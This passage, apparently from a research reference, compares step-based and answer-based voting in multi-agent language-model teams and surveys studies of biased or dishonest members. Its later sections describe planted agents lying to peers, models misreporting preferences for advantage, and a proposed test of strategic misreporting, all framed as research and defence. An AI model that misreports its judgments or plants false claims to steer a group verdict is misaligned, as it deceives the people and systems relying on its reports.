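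In a follow-up, *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox* (2009), Bonnefon asked the same people to judge two versions of one case. In the first experiment, 260 participants saw seven experts' yes-or-no judgments of whether an employee was competent and motivated, with the same totals as before, and chose a verdict after reading the arguments for each procedure. After two unrelated tasks, they saw the same pattern of answers with "incompetent" and "unmotivated" in place of the original words. In the second experiment, 244 other people judged a case in which either quality was enough.

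| Question | Verdict that favours the employee | Procedure that gives it | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and motivated? | Yes | Premise-based | 61% |
| Incompetent and unmotivated? | No | Conclusion-based | 55% |
| Competent or motivated? | Yes | Conclusion-based | 57% |
| Incompetent or unmotivated? | No | Premise-based | 56% |

Most participants chose the verdict that favoured the employee each time, whichever procedure produced it. Changing the wording moved support for a given procedure's verdict by 16 percentage points in the first experiment and 13 in the second. The positive version always came first, so order may have contributed to the difference.

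In a later survey, *The Doctrinal Paradox, a New Challenge for Behavioral Psychologists* (2011), Bonnefon suggests that people choose the procedure that best guards against the mistake they fear most. This would be sensible, because the two procedures guard against opposite mistakes. But he also reports that many people in pilot tests could not apply premise-based voting correctly when asked to. Some participants may simply have picked the kinder verdict.

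### Stakes and discussion

Participants in these experiments judged other people's votes after seeing what each procedure would produce. They didn't belong to the committee or gain anything from its verdict, so the experiments don't test whether voters misreport a premise. When he wrote the survey, Bonnefon knew of only two experimental papers that directly studied how people respond to the paradox, both his own. A direct test of misreporting would pay subjects according to the group's verdict, record their private opinions on the premises and then have them vote. Even then, small payments might not reproduce the pressures on a judge or a hiring committee.

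Jury research comes closer to real group decisions because the subjects deliberate together. Bonnefon cites a 1983 study by Hastie, Penrod and Pennington, which found that juries starting with the facts worked more carefully and were more satisfied than those starting with the verdict. In a 1991 experiment, Kameda varied whether groups combined their opinions before or after the members individually committed to a verdict. People whose own verdict lost were more likely to accept the group's decision and to change their minds if the group had worked through the elements first. But these studies did not concern the paradox itself, and jurors' satisfaction is not evidence that their verdict is correct.

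### What could apply to artificial agents

Missing votes can be a problem for any group, but a program can avoid them more easily than a court can, by requiring each agent to judge every step.

Kennedy deferred because of a human norm that a court owes lower courts clear instructions. An agent has no such reason to defer unless its designer gives it one. A program could tell the agents the majority's answer on each step and ask them to vote on the conclusion as if those answers were correct. If every agent complied, this would amount to premise-based voting, so the program should also record what each agent would have concluded from its own answers, as Kennedy did in his opinion.

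Respect for precedent is also a human norm, but AI agents can have the same difficulty reusing a decision that lacks agreed reasons. For example, a team might accept a plan because two agents think it is cheap and two others think it is safe, while a majority rejects each reason. If the program stores only the verdict, agents that consult it later can't tell whether it should apply to a plan that is safe but expensive. Storing the votes on each reason would at least show them that neither had majority support.

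Bonnefon's findings are most relevant to systems in which one model reads the other agents' votes and writes the final verdict, since his participants had much the same task. Language models learn from human writing and might have similar biases. A designer could test this by giving the model the same table of yes-or-no votes twice, once with the columns labelled "correct" and once with them labelled "flawed", and checking whether it applies the same procedure both times.

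## Experiments on step voting and answer voting by language models

In 2022, Wang and colleagues introduced *self-consistency*, the best-known form of final-answer voting. One language model answers the same question several times, writing out its reasoning each time, and a program returns the most common answer without considering the reasoning. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used self-consistency as a baseline with small models on four benchmarks (sets of test questions with known answers). Its average accuracy was 53.2 percent, compared with 48.6 percent for a single reasoned answer.

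The most common answer can win without a majority, so this vote can be much more accurate than a conclusion-based vote. In the earlier calculations, nine agents who each got any step right with probability 0.9 accepted a sound ten-step argument by conclusion-based voting 17 percent of the time. If each agent instead proposes an answer, and no two wrong answers match, the right answer wins whenever at least two agents reach it, which happens 88 percent of the time.

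In practice, wrong answers often match. Li and Li (2026), in *From Discovery to Decision*, calculate how often the right answer wins a vote when a model answers 16 times and is right with probability 0.3, wrong with probability 0.6 and gives no usable answer otherwise. The right answer wins 7.4 percent of the time if the model always makes the same mistake, and 88.7 percent of the time if its mistakes are spread evenly over 32 wrong answers.

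In experiments with 16 samples, the right answer lost the vote in 2 to 46 percent of the runs in which at least one sample was right, depending on the model and the task. More samples don't necessarily help. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on competition mathematics, going from 16 to 1,024 samples raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 80 to 95 percent, but the share on which the most common answer was right stayed at about 60 percent.

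On a word-sorting task, Li and Li also made the calls less likely to repeat the same mistakes by shuffling the input words before each one. A single call was about as accurate as before, but voting became 21.1 percentage points more accurate.

A yes-or-no vote on a reasoning step can't gain accuracy in this way, because there is only one wrong answer. When agents propose the content of a step instead, their mistakes can be split among several wrong answers, as happens in the next experiment.

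### A vote on each of a million moves

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that votes on every step of a long task. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, so an agent that errs once in a thousand moves would make about a thousand mistakes.

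MAKER uses new agents for each move. Each agent sees the current position, the previous move and a fixed strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The agent replies with its move and the resulting position.

The program collects replies until one has *k* more votes than any other, a rule called *first-to-ahead-by-k*. With *k* = 3, a vote between two replies can end at 3–0, 4–1 or 5–2. The program then passes the winning position to the next agents.

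Suppose that each vote is right with probability *p*, which must be above one half, and that all the wrong votes go to the same wrong reply, which is the worst case. Then:

probability that the right reply wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

With *p* = 0.99, each additional vote in the lead divides the odds of an error by 99. A lead of three votes gives an error probability of about one in a million, which is too high for a million moves. A lead of four gives about one in 100 million.

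To finish a task of *s* steps without error with probability *t*, the program needs a lead of:

*k* = ln(*t*^(−1/*s*) − 1) / ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), rounded up

The top part of this formula is the logarithm of the highest odds of error that each step can have. For *t* = 0.95 and a long task, these odds are about 0.05/*s*. A task with 99 times as many steps therefore needs odds 99 times lower, and at *p* = 0.99 one more vote of lead is enough. The lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. This reference's arithmetic for *t* = 0.95 gives:

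| Probability that one vote is right | Lead needed for 1,000 steps | Lead for 1 million steps | Lead for 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.999 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Voting on larger pieces of the task would cost much more, because two agents rarely agree on a long list of moves. According to Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, with *p* = 0.99 and a million steps, asking each agent for 100 moves at a time roughly doubles the expected cost, and asking for 1,000 at a time multiplies it by about 17,000. A final-answer vote on the whole list of moves would be infeasible.

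Meyerson and colleagues chose a model by estimating the cost of the full run from each model's prices and its error rate on a sample of moves. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini was the cheapest commercial model for the run, although one of the others cost less per word and another made fewer errors. The team says that using gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the others.

The estimated requirement was *k* = 3, so the run took at least three calls per move, or more than three million in all. Few moves were still undecided after three rounds of votes, and the remaining calls added almost nothing to the cost. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

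### Why MAKER needs steps known in advance

MAKER is a form of premise-based voting, because the program assembles the solution from the winning moves, and the solution is right if and only if every move is. It also follows List's sequential procedure, because the agents treat each winning position as settled. The agents don't vote separately on the whole solution, so the experiment can't show whether such a vote would give a different result.

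The design relies on several features of the puzzle. The rules and the strategy determine one correct move in every position, so all the agents face the same question and the program can count identical replies. The designer can choose *k* because the number of moves is known beforehand, and can estimate *p* from a sample because the moves are much alike. Agents writing a proof or a legal argument have none of these advantages, since they may choose different steps or disagree about how many are needed.

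Meyerson and colleagues distinguish executing a plan from coming up with one, and MAKER tests only execution. In a preliminary experiment on coming up with plans, agents proposed ways to split a multiplication problem into smaller ones, and other agents voted on the proposals. With larger values of *k*, the system multiplied five-digit numbers without error and reached 95 percent accuracy on six-digit ones. This task is closer to ordinary reasoning, where the agents must also settle the agenda.

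### Steps that lead nowhere

Unlike the moves in the Tower of Hanoi, which all matter, many steps in a model's ordinary reasoning do not. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 1,260 *traces*, the reasoning that models write before they answer. Language models split each trace into short steps and marked how the steps depended on one another, for instance when one step followed from another or corrected it. Another model judged whether the reasoning steps in the mathematics and science traces were correct.

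For the three models trained to reason at length, the erroneous steps divided as follows:

| Role of the erroneous step | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Not connected to the final answer | 79.6% |
| Used to reach a correct answer | 6.0% |
| Used to reach a wrong answer | 14.4% |

Most of the unconnected errors came from lines of reasoning that the model abandoned. If a team treated every step as a premise and accepted an answer only when all the steps passed, it would reject many correct answers because of mistakes that didn't affect them. One model's traces on competition problems averaged 456 steps, so there were many chances for such a mistake.

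Models also write some false steps as temporary assumptions. Lee and colleagues found 161 cases of proof by contradiction, where the model assumes something to refute it, and about 2,500 patterns in which it assumes alternatives one at a time. Agents could correctly judge such an assumption false even though the argument needs it.

A better agenda includes only the steps that the answer depends on, found by working backwards from the answer. Even then, about three in ten errors in those steps led to a correct answer, so a vote on the steps is a more reliable test of the argument than of the answer.

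The 79.6 percent figure depends on how well a model traces the links between steps. When Lee and colleagues compared the model's links with human annotations, it scored 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A missed link can make an error look unused, so the true share may be lower.

The written links also may not show what influenced the model. Lee and colleagues compared these links with a measure of influence that hides one step from the model and records how much the probabilities of a later step change. On one model's mathematics traces, this measure predicted the links little better than choosing the nearest earlier steps did.

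### Weighing an answer by its reasoning

*Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines separate traces by working back from each answer in this way. Four small models each answer every question three times, giving 12 traces per question. A larger model turns each trace into a graph that links every step to its premises. A program then groups steps with similar wording, and the larger model checks which of them make the same claim.

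Each merged step gets a weight. For a basic fact, it is the share of traces that state it. For any other step, it is:

weight = share of traces that state the step × average weight of its premises

If different traces support a step with different sets of premises, the program uses the set with the highest average weight. For example, if 8 of the 12 traces state a step, and its two sets of premises have average weights of 0.5 and 0.3, the step's weight is 8/12 × 0.5, or about 0.33.

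The program scores the answers in the same way and returns the one with the highest weight. For example, if seven traces give one answer with support of 0.4 and five give another with support of 0.6, the weights are 0.23 and 0.25, so the program returns the minority's answer.

This is not pure conclusion-based voting, because the reasoning can overturn the vote on the answer. It isn't pure premise-based voting either, for three reasons:

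- The number of traces that reach an answer affects its weight directly, whereas premise-based voting ignores members' own conclusions.
- The program averages the premises instead of requiring each to pass. If an argument needs three premises with weights of 1, 1 and 0.1, their average is still 0.7, although almost no trace supports the third.
- A trace that does not state a step hasn't rejected it. The weights count how often a claim appears, and the program never asks the other agents whether they accept it.

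Parulekar and colleagues compared the method with majority voting on the same traces, using 1,619 questions from seven benchmarks and three runs of each question. The method was right 69.4 percent of the time and majority voting 69.0 percent. It corrected 110 of majority voting's answers and spoiled 91:

| Type of question | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Tax law, science and medicine | 58 | 33 |
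| Weighing evidence in stories | 45 | 45 |
| Formal logic | 7 | 13 |
| All | 110 | 91 |

A fair coin tossed 201 times would split at least as unevenly as 110 to 91 about one time in five, so the overall gain could be chance, though the gain on law, science and medicine is less likely to be. Most of the improvement came from tied votes, which were about 5 percent of the cases. In those, the method was right 49.4 percent of the time, compared with 40.9 percent for a random choice among the tied answers.

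The pattern may arise because correct traces on tax questions tend to cite the same rules and facts, which gives the right answer a high weight, while correct traces on the story questions reach the right answer in different ways. In nine of the 13 spoiled logic answers, the right answer was "uncertain", and Parulekar and colleagues suggest that traces reach that answer in too many different ways for their steps to merge. A rule that rewards shared reasoning is thus biased against conclusions that people can reach by several routes.

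The method used about four times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) as majority voting. Replacing the larger model with a smaller one lowered accuracy in one run from 69.9 to 68.3 percent, slightly below the 68.9 percent for majority voting. Leaving out the check on whether similarly worded steps make the same claim lowered it to 67.5 percent.

The graph may still be useful as a record of reasons. In a small study, 18 students looked for the main reason behind an answer and the point where the traces diverged. They were right 82 percent of the time both with the graphs and with the 12 traces plus a vote count, but their median time was 3.4 minutes with the graphs and 5.1 minutes with the traces. This lends some support to Pettit's view that a group should be able to state its grounds.

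### Judging the points of disagreement

Yang and colleagues' own system, AgentAuditor, settles contested steps by comparing evidence instead of counting votes. It arranges the agents' traces in a tree, where shared steps form a common path and disagreements create branches. At each branching point, an auditor model compares the next few steps of each branch and chooses the branch with the better evidence. Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on examples in which the popular branch was sometimes wrong, so that it would not simply follow the majority.

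They compared it with majority voting and with a model that judged the agents' full answers. The table shows how often each method was right on school mathematics and on harder competition problems:

| Method | School problems, majority right | School problems, only a minority right | Competition problems, majority right | Competition problems, only a minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
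| Model judging full answers | 89.6% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |

Majority voting's results follow from how the questions were sorted, so the useful comparison is between the right answers the auditor recovers and the ones it loses. By this reference's calculation, the auditor beats majority voting on the school problems if the agents who are right are in the minority in more than 4 percent of the cases where at least one agent is right. The threshold is about 9 percent on the competition problems.

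In the full tests, AgentAuditor was about 3.2 points more accurate than majority voting on average. The gain was smaller for stronger models. On school mathematics, it was 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.4 to 0.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose majority votes were already right more than 92 percent of the time. AgentAuditor can't recover an answer that no agent has found.

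Like a dictatorship, AgentAuditor avoids the voting paradox because one judge settles every disagreement. The agents supply the options, and the quality of the result is limited by how well the auditor judges them.

*Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, a thesis finished in December 2024, compared voting with two other ways for agents to settle on an answer after a discussion. Under consensus, the agents keep talking until they agree, and under a judge protocol, one agent picks the answer. With Llama 3 models, consensus did better on knowledge questions, while voting and judging did better on logic questions. Longer discussions lowered accuracy, but having each agent write its own solution first helped. These results are for whole answers rather than individual reasoning steps, and the models are now old.

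### Mistakes that agents share

Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 random moves to look for shared mistakes, and found no move that it got wrong both times. But if each run had about ten errors, this result is still compatible with the model repeating up to about a quarter of its mistakes.

The full run showed that some mistakes were shared. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both be wrong on only one or two of the million moves. Both were wrong on many more moves when the program allowed very long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Such replies were signs that the model was confused, so the final system discarded them and asked again, which reduced the number of shared errors.

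One move still took 18 rounds of voting. Two wrong candidates in the sample replies proposed the same illegal move but recorded the resulting position differently, so MAKER counted them separately, which split the wrong votes. Li and Li prove that merging wrong answers can never help the right one in a plurality vote, and the same reasoning suggests this move would have been harder to settle if MAKER had compared only the moves.

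Different models share fewer mistakes than copies of one model, but they still share many. In one of Parulekar and colleagues' runs, four models wrote three traces each, and at least one of the 12 traces was right on 93.6 percent of the questions. When one model wrote all 12, the figure was between 83.4 and 87.0 percent, depending on the model. The extra right answers rarely won the majority vote, which was right on 68.9 percent of the questions with the mixed team and 68.3 percent with the best single models.

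Across the three runs, all 12 traces gave the same answer in 24 percent of cases. That answer was wrong about one time in eight, or in 3 percent of all cases. Twelve independent guesses that were each wrong four times in ten would all be wrong in only about one case in 60,000. Hard questions that mislead every model probably explain much of the difference, but a program can't tell these unanimous errors from correct unanimous answers using the votes alone.

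### Testing how often the two votes disagree

None of these studies reports how often a vote on the steps and a vote on the answer give opposite verdicts. One of Parulekar and colleagues' examples comes close to such a split. The question was whether Alice counts as a relative of Bob under a tax rule that covers children of the taxpayer's brothers and sisters. Eight of the 12 traces ended in the wrong answer, which was no. Where the two sides diverged, four traces had the step that Alice is the daughter of Bob's brother, which supports the right answer. Only three had the step that Bob is Alice's uncle, and those three went on to the wrong answer.

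This is not the doctrinal paradox, because the other five traces stated neither step. Both steps are true, so a yes-or-no vote on them would not have revealed the mistake, which was to treat Alice as the taxpayer.

The test proposed earlier for the probability estimates would measure the paradox directly, because it records every agent's votes on the steps and the conclusion. To get the steps, a designer could take the best-supported argument for an answer from a graph like Parulekar and colleagues', keep only the steps the answer depends on, and write out any hidden assumption, such as who the taxpayer is. Each agent should judge the whole argument in a separate run from the steps, because an agent that has just rejected a step may reject the conclusion only to be consistent.

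Besides the frequency of the paradox, the designer would need to report how often the majority rejects a step but accepts the argument, which cannot happen if every agent follows the connection rule. The designer would also need to report how often the argument is sound when the two verdicts conflict. This figure shows which procedure to trust, and it needs the most data. With 100 conflicts, its margin of error is about ten percentage points. If the paradox occurs in a fifth of the arguments, the designer needs about 500 arguments to find that many.

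### What benchmark results can show

Benchmarks have known answers, so researchers can count how many wrong answers each method corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong. But the benchmarks in these comparisons score only the final answer. A team that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning gets full marks, so the scores don't show the main advantage that Bovens and Rabinowicz found for premise-based voting, which is reaching the right verdict for the right reasons. Judging the steps requires separate labels, which in *ReasoningFlow* came from another language model.

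The number of possible answers also matters. Several of the benchmarks offer only two to four answers, so wrong votes are likely to fall on the same one. Voting may do better on open questions, where wrong answers can vary more, provided that a program can identify answers that mean the same thing.

In the comparisons by Parulekar and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, the voting models were small, mostly with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Yang and colleagues' gains nearly vanished when a better model worked on easy problems. Stronger agents may need less help, or the problems may just have been too easy to show a difference. Tests on harder problems would be needed to distinguish these explanations.

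The agents in all these experiments were also trying to answer correctly. They made mistakes, sometimes the same ones, but none chose a step to get wrong on purpose, as a team member with its own aim would.

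## Experiments with a biased or dishonest member in a language-model team

The danger from a biased member depends on how likely a language model with a stake in the verdict is to misreport its judgment, and on how much one false report can change the team's decision. Researchers have mostly studied the second factor, usually by instructing a model to argue for a wrong answer. These experiments show how much damage a dishonest member can do, but not how likely a model is to become dishonest.

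### Do models misreport when it pays?

The most direct test would give a model a preference, show it the other votes and record its ballot. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 600 small elections for this test. Each election gives the model an assigned ranking of the options, everyone else's ballots and the voting rule. A program then tries every ballot the model could have cast to check whether a dishonest one would have produced a result higher in its assigned ranking, and whether the model cast such a ballot. The paper reports baseline calculations but no results for language models. Its elections also pick one winner from several options instead of settling linked propositions.

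*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested a different procedure, in which models reported their preferences to a program that matched them with partners. Under two strategy-proof rules, the models mostly reported honestly, as theory predicts. Under the Boston mechanism, a rule that rewards some false reports, the models that misreported got better partners than they would have if everyone had been honest. This last result comes from an analysis added after the planned one. The models also knew everyone's preferences, which makes useful lies easier to find.

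An agent's false report can be a mistake rather than a strategy. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) includes a small auction test in which honest bidding was the best strategy. One model bid its exact value of 90 in all 30 runs, while a smaller model did so only once. The smaller model's bids ranged from 75 to 100, which looks more like inaccuracy than strategy.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) compares models with a precise prediction from economics. An adviser knows a number and reports it to a receiver, but wants the receiver to act as if the number were somewhat higher. The receiver can't trust an exact report, because the adviser would always raise it. So in equilibrium, the adviser reveals only the range the number falls in.

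Eight models sent nearly 40,000 reports. Without guidance, they simply stated the number plus their bias, so a receiver who had learned this habit could subtract the bias. When the researchers told the models how many ranges the equilibrium has, the strongest reasoning model stated the right range in 84 to 99 percent of its messages, while models without reasoning never did. Reporting ranges usually left the adviser worse off, because the receiver was already correcting for the bias. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the models would do if reporting ranges benefited them.

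Voting no on every step of an argument takes much less ingenuity, and a vote-counting program doesn't correct for bias as the receiver did. A model whose judgments lean towards one verdict could therefore reverse the team's decision without working out any strategy.

### The effect of one planted member

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one model make a decision after reading answers and reasons from five peer models. They instructed up to five of the peers to argue for a wrong answer. The tasks covered academic questions, questions about social bias and the choice of software tools. Most deciding models withstood one or two such peers, but their accuracy fell sharply when there were three. A majority vote among the five peers would fail at the same point, so having a model decide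 was little better than taking a majority vote. When all five peers argued for a wrong answer, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10 percent of the time.

Ko and colleagues found that a single planted peer did more harm when it wrote a longer argument. On social-bias questions where the text settled the answer, lengthening the argument from one sentence to three paragraphs cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B by about 10 points. A vote that hides the arguments would remove the advantage of length, but the study did not test majority voting, and it used models that are now old.

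Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, measured the effect of a single wrong peer on 23 open-weight models. Each model answered alone and then answered again after reading what its peers supposedly thought. The table shows how often it dropped a correct answer for the peers' wrong one:

| Type of question | One wrong peer | Four wrong peers who agree |
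|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice | 11.2% | 22.8% |
| Hard science, multiple choice | 36.5% | 54.8% |
| Factual recall, no options given | 42.5% | 71.0% |

Models yielded most on questions where they had no way to check the answer for themselves.

Wrong peers also affect members who were already wrong. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), members who started with a wrong answer switched to the peers' wrong answer 56.8 percent of the time when all the peers agreed on it. This matters for final-answer voting, where the right answer often wins only because the wrong votes are split among several answers.

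A planted member can do far more damage when it holds evidence that the others lack. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave each of five agents a partial view of an object moving between containers. Together, the views showed where the object ended up, but only two agents had seen the last move. Teams of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok 4.5 worked through 120 such stories twice, once with every agent honest and once with one of those two agents lying.

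At least three of the other four agents found the right place in 72.5 percent of the honest runs but only 14.2 percent of the runs with a liar. In about half of the failed runs with a liar, a majority chose the wrong place, and in the rest no place got a majority. Grok 4.5 did best in the honest runs and worst with a liar. The models ran with low reasoning effort or none, so more careful reasoning might have protected them better.

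By contrast, *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that one saboteur did little damage in teams that ranked items by their value for survival. It attributes this to discussion diluting extreme opinions, which also stopped the teams from following their most expert member. The difference from Yan and colleagues' result probably comes from the task. Every agent can judge for itself how useful a rope is, but in their experiment three of the five agents had no independent way to know about the object's last move. A reasoning step that only two specialists can judge has the same weakness, because the vote is tied if one of them lies.

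### False claims and false answers

Yan and colleagues' design comes closest to separating the effect of a false premise from that of a false vote. The 14.2 percent excludes the liar's own vote, so all the damage came from the claim it put into the discussion. In a further test with GPT-5.5, the witness spoke once and left before the discussion and the final vote. When it said nothing useful, the team still found the right place in 93 of 120 stories. When it gave a false account, the success rate was 47 percentage points lower. Saying nothing useful did little harm here because the remaining agents had enough evidence between them, but in a close vote abstaining can be as effective as a lie.

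The other agents mentioned the true and false accounts about equally often. But about 71 percent of their statements endorsed the place that the liar's account supported, while 25 percent endorsed the place that the honest witness's account supported. By the last round, more than half the agents had both accounts in their chain of evidence, but fewer than 45 percent of them voted for the truth.

*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) measured both claims and positions in discussions of news articles. It gave one agent misinformation and an opposing stance, while the others had true but partial evidence. After the discussion, 37.4 percent of honest agents repeated the misinformation in their conclusions, and 58.9 percent of the teams' final outputs contained it. The share of critical facts that survived three rounds fell from 46.5 to 19.3 percent. GPT-4.1, the model in these teams, detected every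 piece of misinformation when it had the complete article.

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, edited messages between two agents to find out which part persuades. One agent drafts an answer and the other reviews it with its own evidence. Changing only the final answer and the sentence stating the conclusion significantly changed the reviewer's answers in four of nine combinations of model and task, so a false conclusion can mislead even when the reasoning doesn't support it.

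Reasoning usually adds to a peer's influence. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) found that a peer's reasoning without its final answer swayed other models more than the answer alone did, though the size of the effect depended on the model. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) found 487 cases in which an agent kept its answer after seeing only its peers' answers but changed it after reading their reasons. Some changes were corrections and others were new mistakes. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, a one-line reason raised the rate of yielding on general-knowledge questions by only 2.1 points. These experiments don't fully isolate the effect of false steps, because a chain of reasoning usually gives away the answer it leads to.

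Batra and colleagues also made agents answer immediately after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. Of the Qwen3.5-9B agents that changed their answer during debate, 65 percent had already settled on the new answer at that point. When agents reconsidered without seeing their peers, the figure was 22 percent. The reasons such an agent writes afterwards may be written to justify an answer it has already adopted. A team that collects step votes after a debate could therefore record false grounds for its verdict, as a committee of strategic voters would, even though no agent meant to deceive. Collecting the step votes before the agents see one another's answers avoids this.

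### Positions in the team

A biased agent need not be a voter. The table sets the theory for each position beside the available evidence:

| Position | What the theory predicts | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Voter on steps | One false vote on a close step can defeat the whole argument, so the member has more leverage than in a vote on the answer | False claims in a discussion, but not false votes on steps |
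| Voter on answers | Lying about the reasons gains nothing, and one vote matters only if the others are split | How a planted answer changes other members' answers, not the effect of its vote alone |
| Author of the decomposition | Can reverse the verdict by merging or splitting steps, without voting | Nothing with a biased author |
| Merger of equivalent steps | Can create or destroy a majority by deciding which claims match | Honest mistakes only |
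| Writer of the summary | Can overrule every vote unless a program checks the text against the count | Honest writers that lose right answers |

The closest evidence on how a planner, the agent that breaks a question into parts, can affect a team comes from agents whose work others build on. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) put faulty agents into teams of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Performance fell by 23.7 points in chains, where each agent passes its work to the next, by 10.5 in teams of equals, and by 5.5 in teams with a supervisor who compared several versions. A planner resembles the first agent in a chain because everyone else works from what it produces, but no agent in these experiments chose the questions for a vote.

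Mergers make mistakes even when they are unbiased. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists a failure in which a group treats answers as equivalent although they refer to different people, dates or values. Parulekar and colleagues' system was less accurate without its check for such mistakes.

Merging repeated reasoning can also protect a team. Yang and colleagues' system does this, so a mistake that many agents share doesn't gain weight from repetition. This would reduce the influence of a planted claim that honest agents pass on, as they did in Yan and colleagues' stories. But merging gives more power to whoever decides what counts as a repetition, and if they are biased, they could merge a correct minority argument into a wrong one.

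The writer of the summary can lose a right answer the team has already found. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) compares the first answer with the final output on 371 school mathematics problems in one run of ChatEval, a system whose agents discuss problems in different roles. The final output was wrong on 36 problems where the first answer was right, and right on six where the first answer was wrong. On one problem, the first and last agents to speak both gave the correct answer, 12, but the final output was 10. A program that copied the winning answer from a vote count could not make this mistake.

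Gong and colleagues' reviewers also wrote a final answer. When they saw a draft, they gave wrong answers to 11 percent of the questions that they answered correctly without one. The rate reached 32 percent for the worst combination of model and task. Of 82 such errors that the researchers checked, 77 were copied from the draft. The drafts contained ordinary errors, not planted ones, so a biased drafter could presumably do at least as much harm.

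### A test of misreported premises

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a model with a stake in the conclusion misreports a premise in a step vote. An experiment could test this with five agents and a set of five-step arguments, half of them sound and half with one flawed step. One agent first judges every step privately with nothing at stake. The experimenter then tells that agent that it benefits if the team rejects the argument, but does not tell it to lie, because an instruction to lie would test obedience.

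In the main condition, a program derives the verdict from the votes on the steps. In the control condition, the test agent has the same stake and still reports on the steps, but the team decides the verdict by voting on the whole argument, so the agent gains nothing from false reports about the steps. If the agent rejects more steps in the main condition than in the control, it is probably responding to the incentive.

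The outcome measure is the share of privately accepted steps that the agent rejects when it has a stake. Since a model's answers vary from run to run, the designer should subtract the share of those steps that it rejects in a second private run. For a member who cares only about the verdict, the theory predicts that the share approaches 100 percent under step voting. The control gives such a member no reason to lie. A further condition could tell the agent that it benefits when the team judges each step correctly, and it should then vote honestly.

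To measure the damage, the program can replace the agent's votes with its private judgments and count how often the verdict changes. Telling a 10 percent rate of false votes from a 20 percent rate would take about 200 accepted steps in each condition, or more if the agent's votes on steps of the same argument are correlated.

### Defences and their cost to honest teams

Teaching agents to resist their peers also makes them resist correction. Hussain and Nielbo tested six methods, each with peers who were unanimously wrong and with peers who were unanimously right. The strongest published prompt raised the share of correct answers that models kept against wrong peers by 7.9 points on general-knowledge questions, but lowered the share of wrong answers that they corrected when the peers were right by 15.3 points. By this reference's arithmetic, the prompt improves overall accuracy only if cases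 where the model is right and its peers are wrong are at least about twice as common as the reverse.

Reasoning step by step before answering was the one exception to the usual trade-off between resistance and openness to correction. On general-knowledge subjects where the models could work out the answer, it improved resistance by 7.2 points and openness to correction by 9.6. On hard science and factual recall, the trade-off remained. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), the same instruction cut the rate at which models gave in to a wrong group from 13.3 to 6.7 percent. But *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* found that it can also entrench an agent's first mistake when every peer has the right answer.

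Ignoring suspect messages has a similar drawback. When Gong and colleagues removed drafts that they knew were wrong, the reviewer's accuracy rose by 1.7 to 10.9 points, depending on the task. Removing correct drafts lowered it by 20.7 to 25.4 points. A program that decides which drafts to remove must therefore choose correctly about 66 percent of the time on one task and 94 percent on another to avoid lowering accuracy overall. Telling the reviewer to put its own evidence first did not help.

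A team can also weight members by their past reliability. In *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025), accuracy on one benchmark stayed near 31 percent with one to four adversaries, while unweighted methods never exceeded 24 percent. Even 31 percent is poor, and the comparison covers only teams with an adversary. Batra and colleagues found that a stated track record swayed models more than a professional title, so the program should calculate the record itself instead of letting members describe their own.

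Extra agents with no evidence of their own can make a team more cautious. Yan and colleagues added three observers who read the discussion but didn't take part. The observers reached the right majority about as often as the participants (32 times against 31) but the wrong one much less often (18 times against 51). When the observers joined in, the whole group reached 90 percent fewer wrong majorities, but also fewer right ones. This suits a team for which a wrong verdict is worse than no verdict.

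If a team votes without discussion, a planted member can influence the result only through its own vote. Honest teams lose little accuracy by skipping discussion when all members see the same question. Batra and colleagues found that debate was about one point more accurate than an initial majority vote for two models, with no clear gain for a third. Debate also made unanimous wrong answers 3 to 7 points more common than when agents reconsidered alone. In Yan and colleagues' stories, though, no team had a correct majority before its members shared what they had seen.

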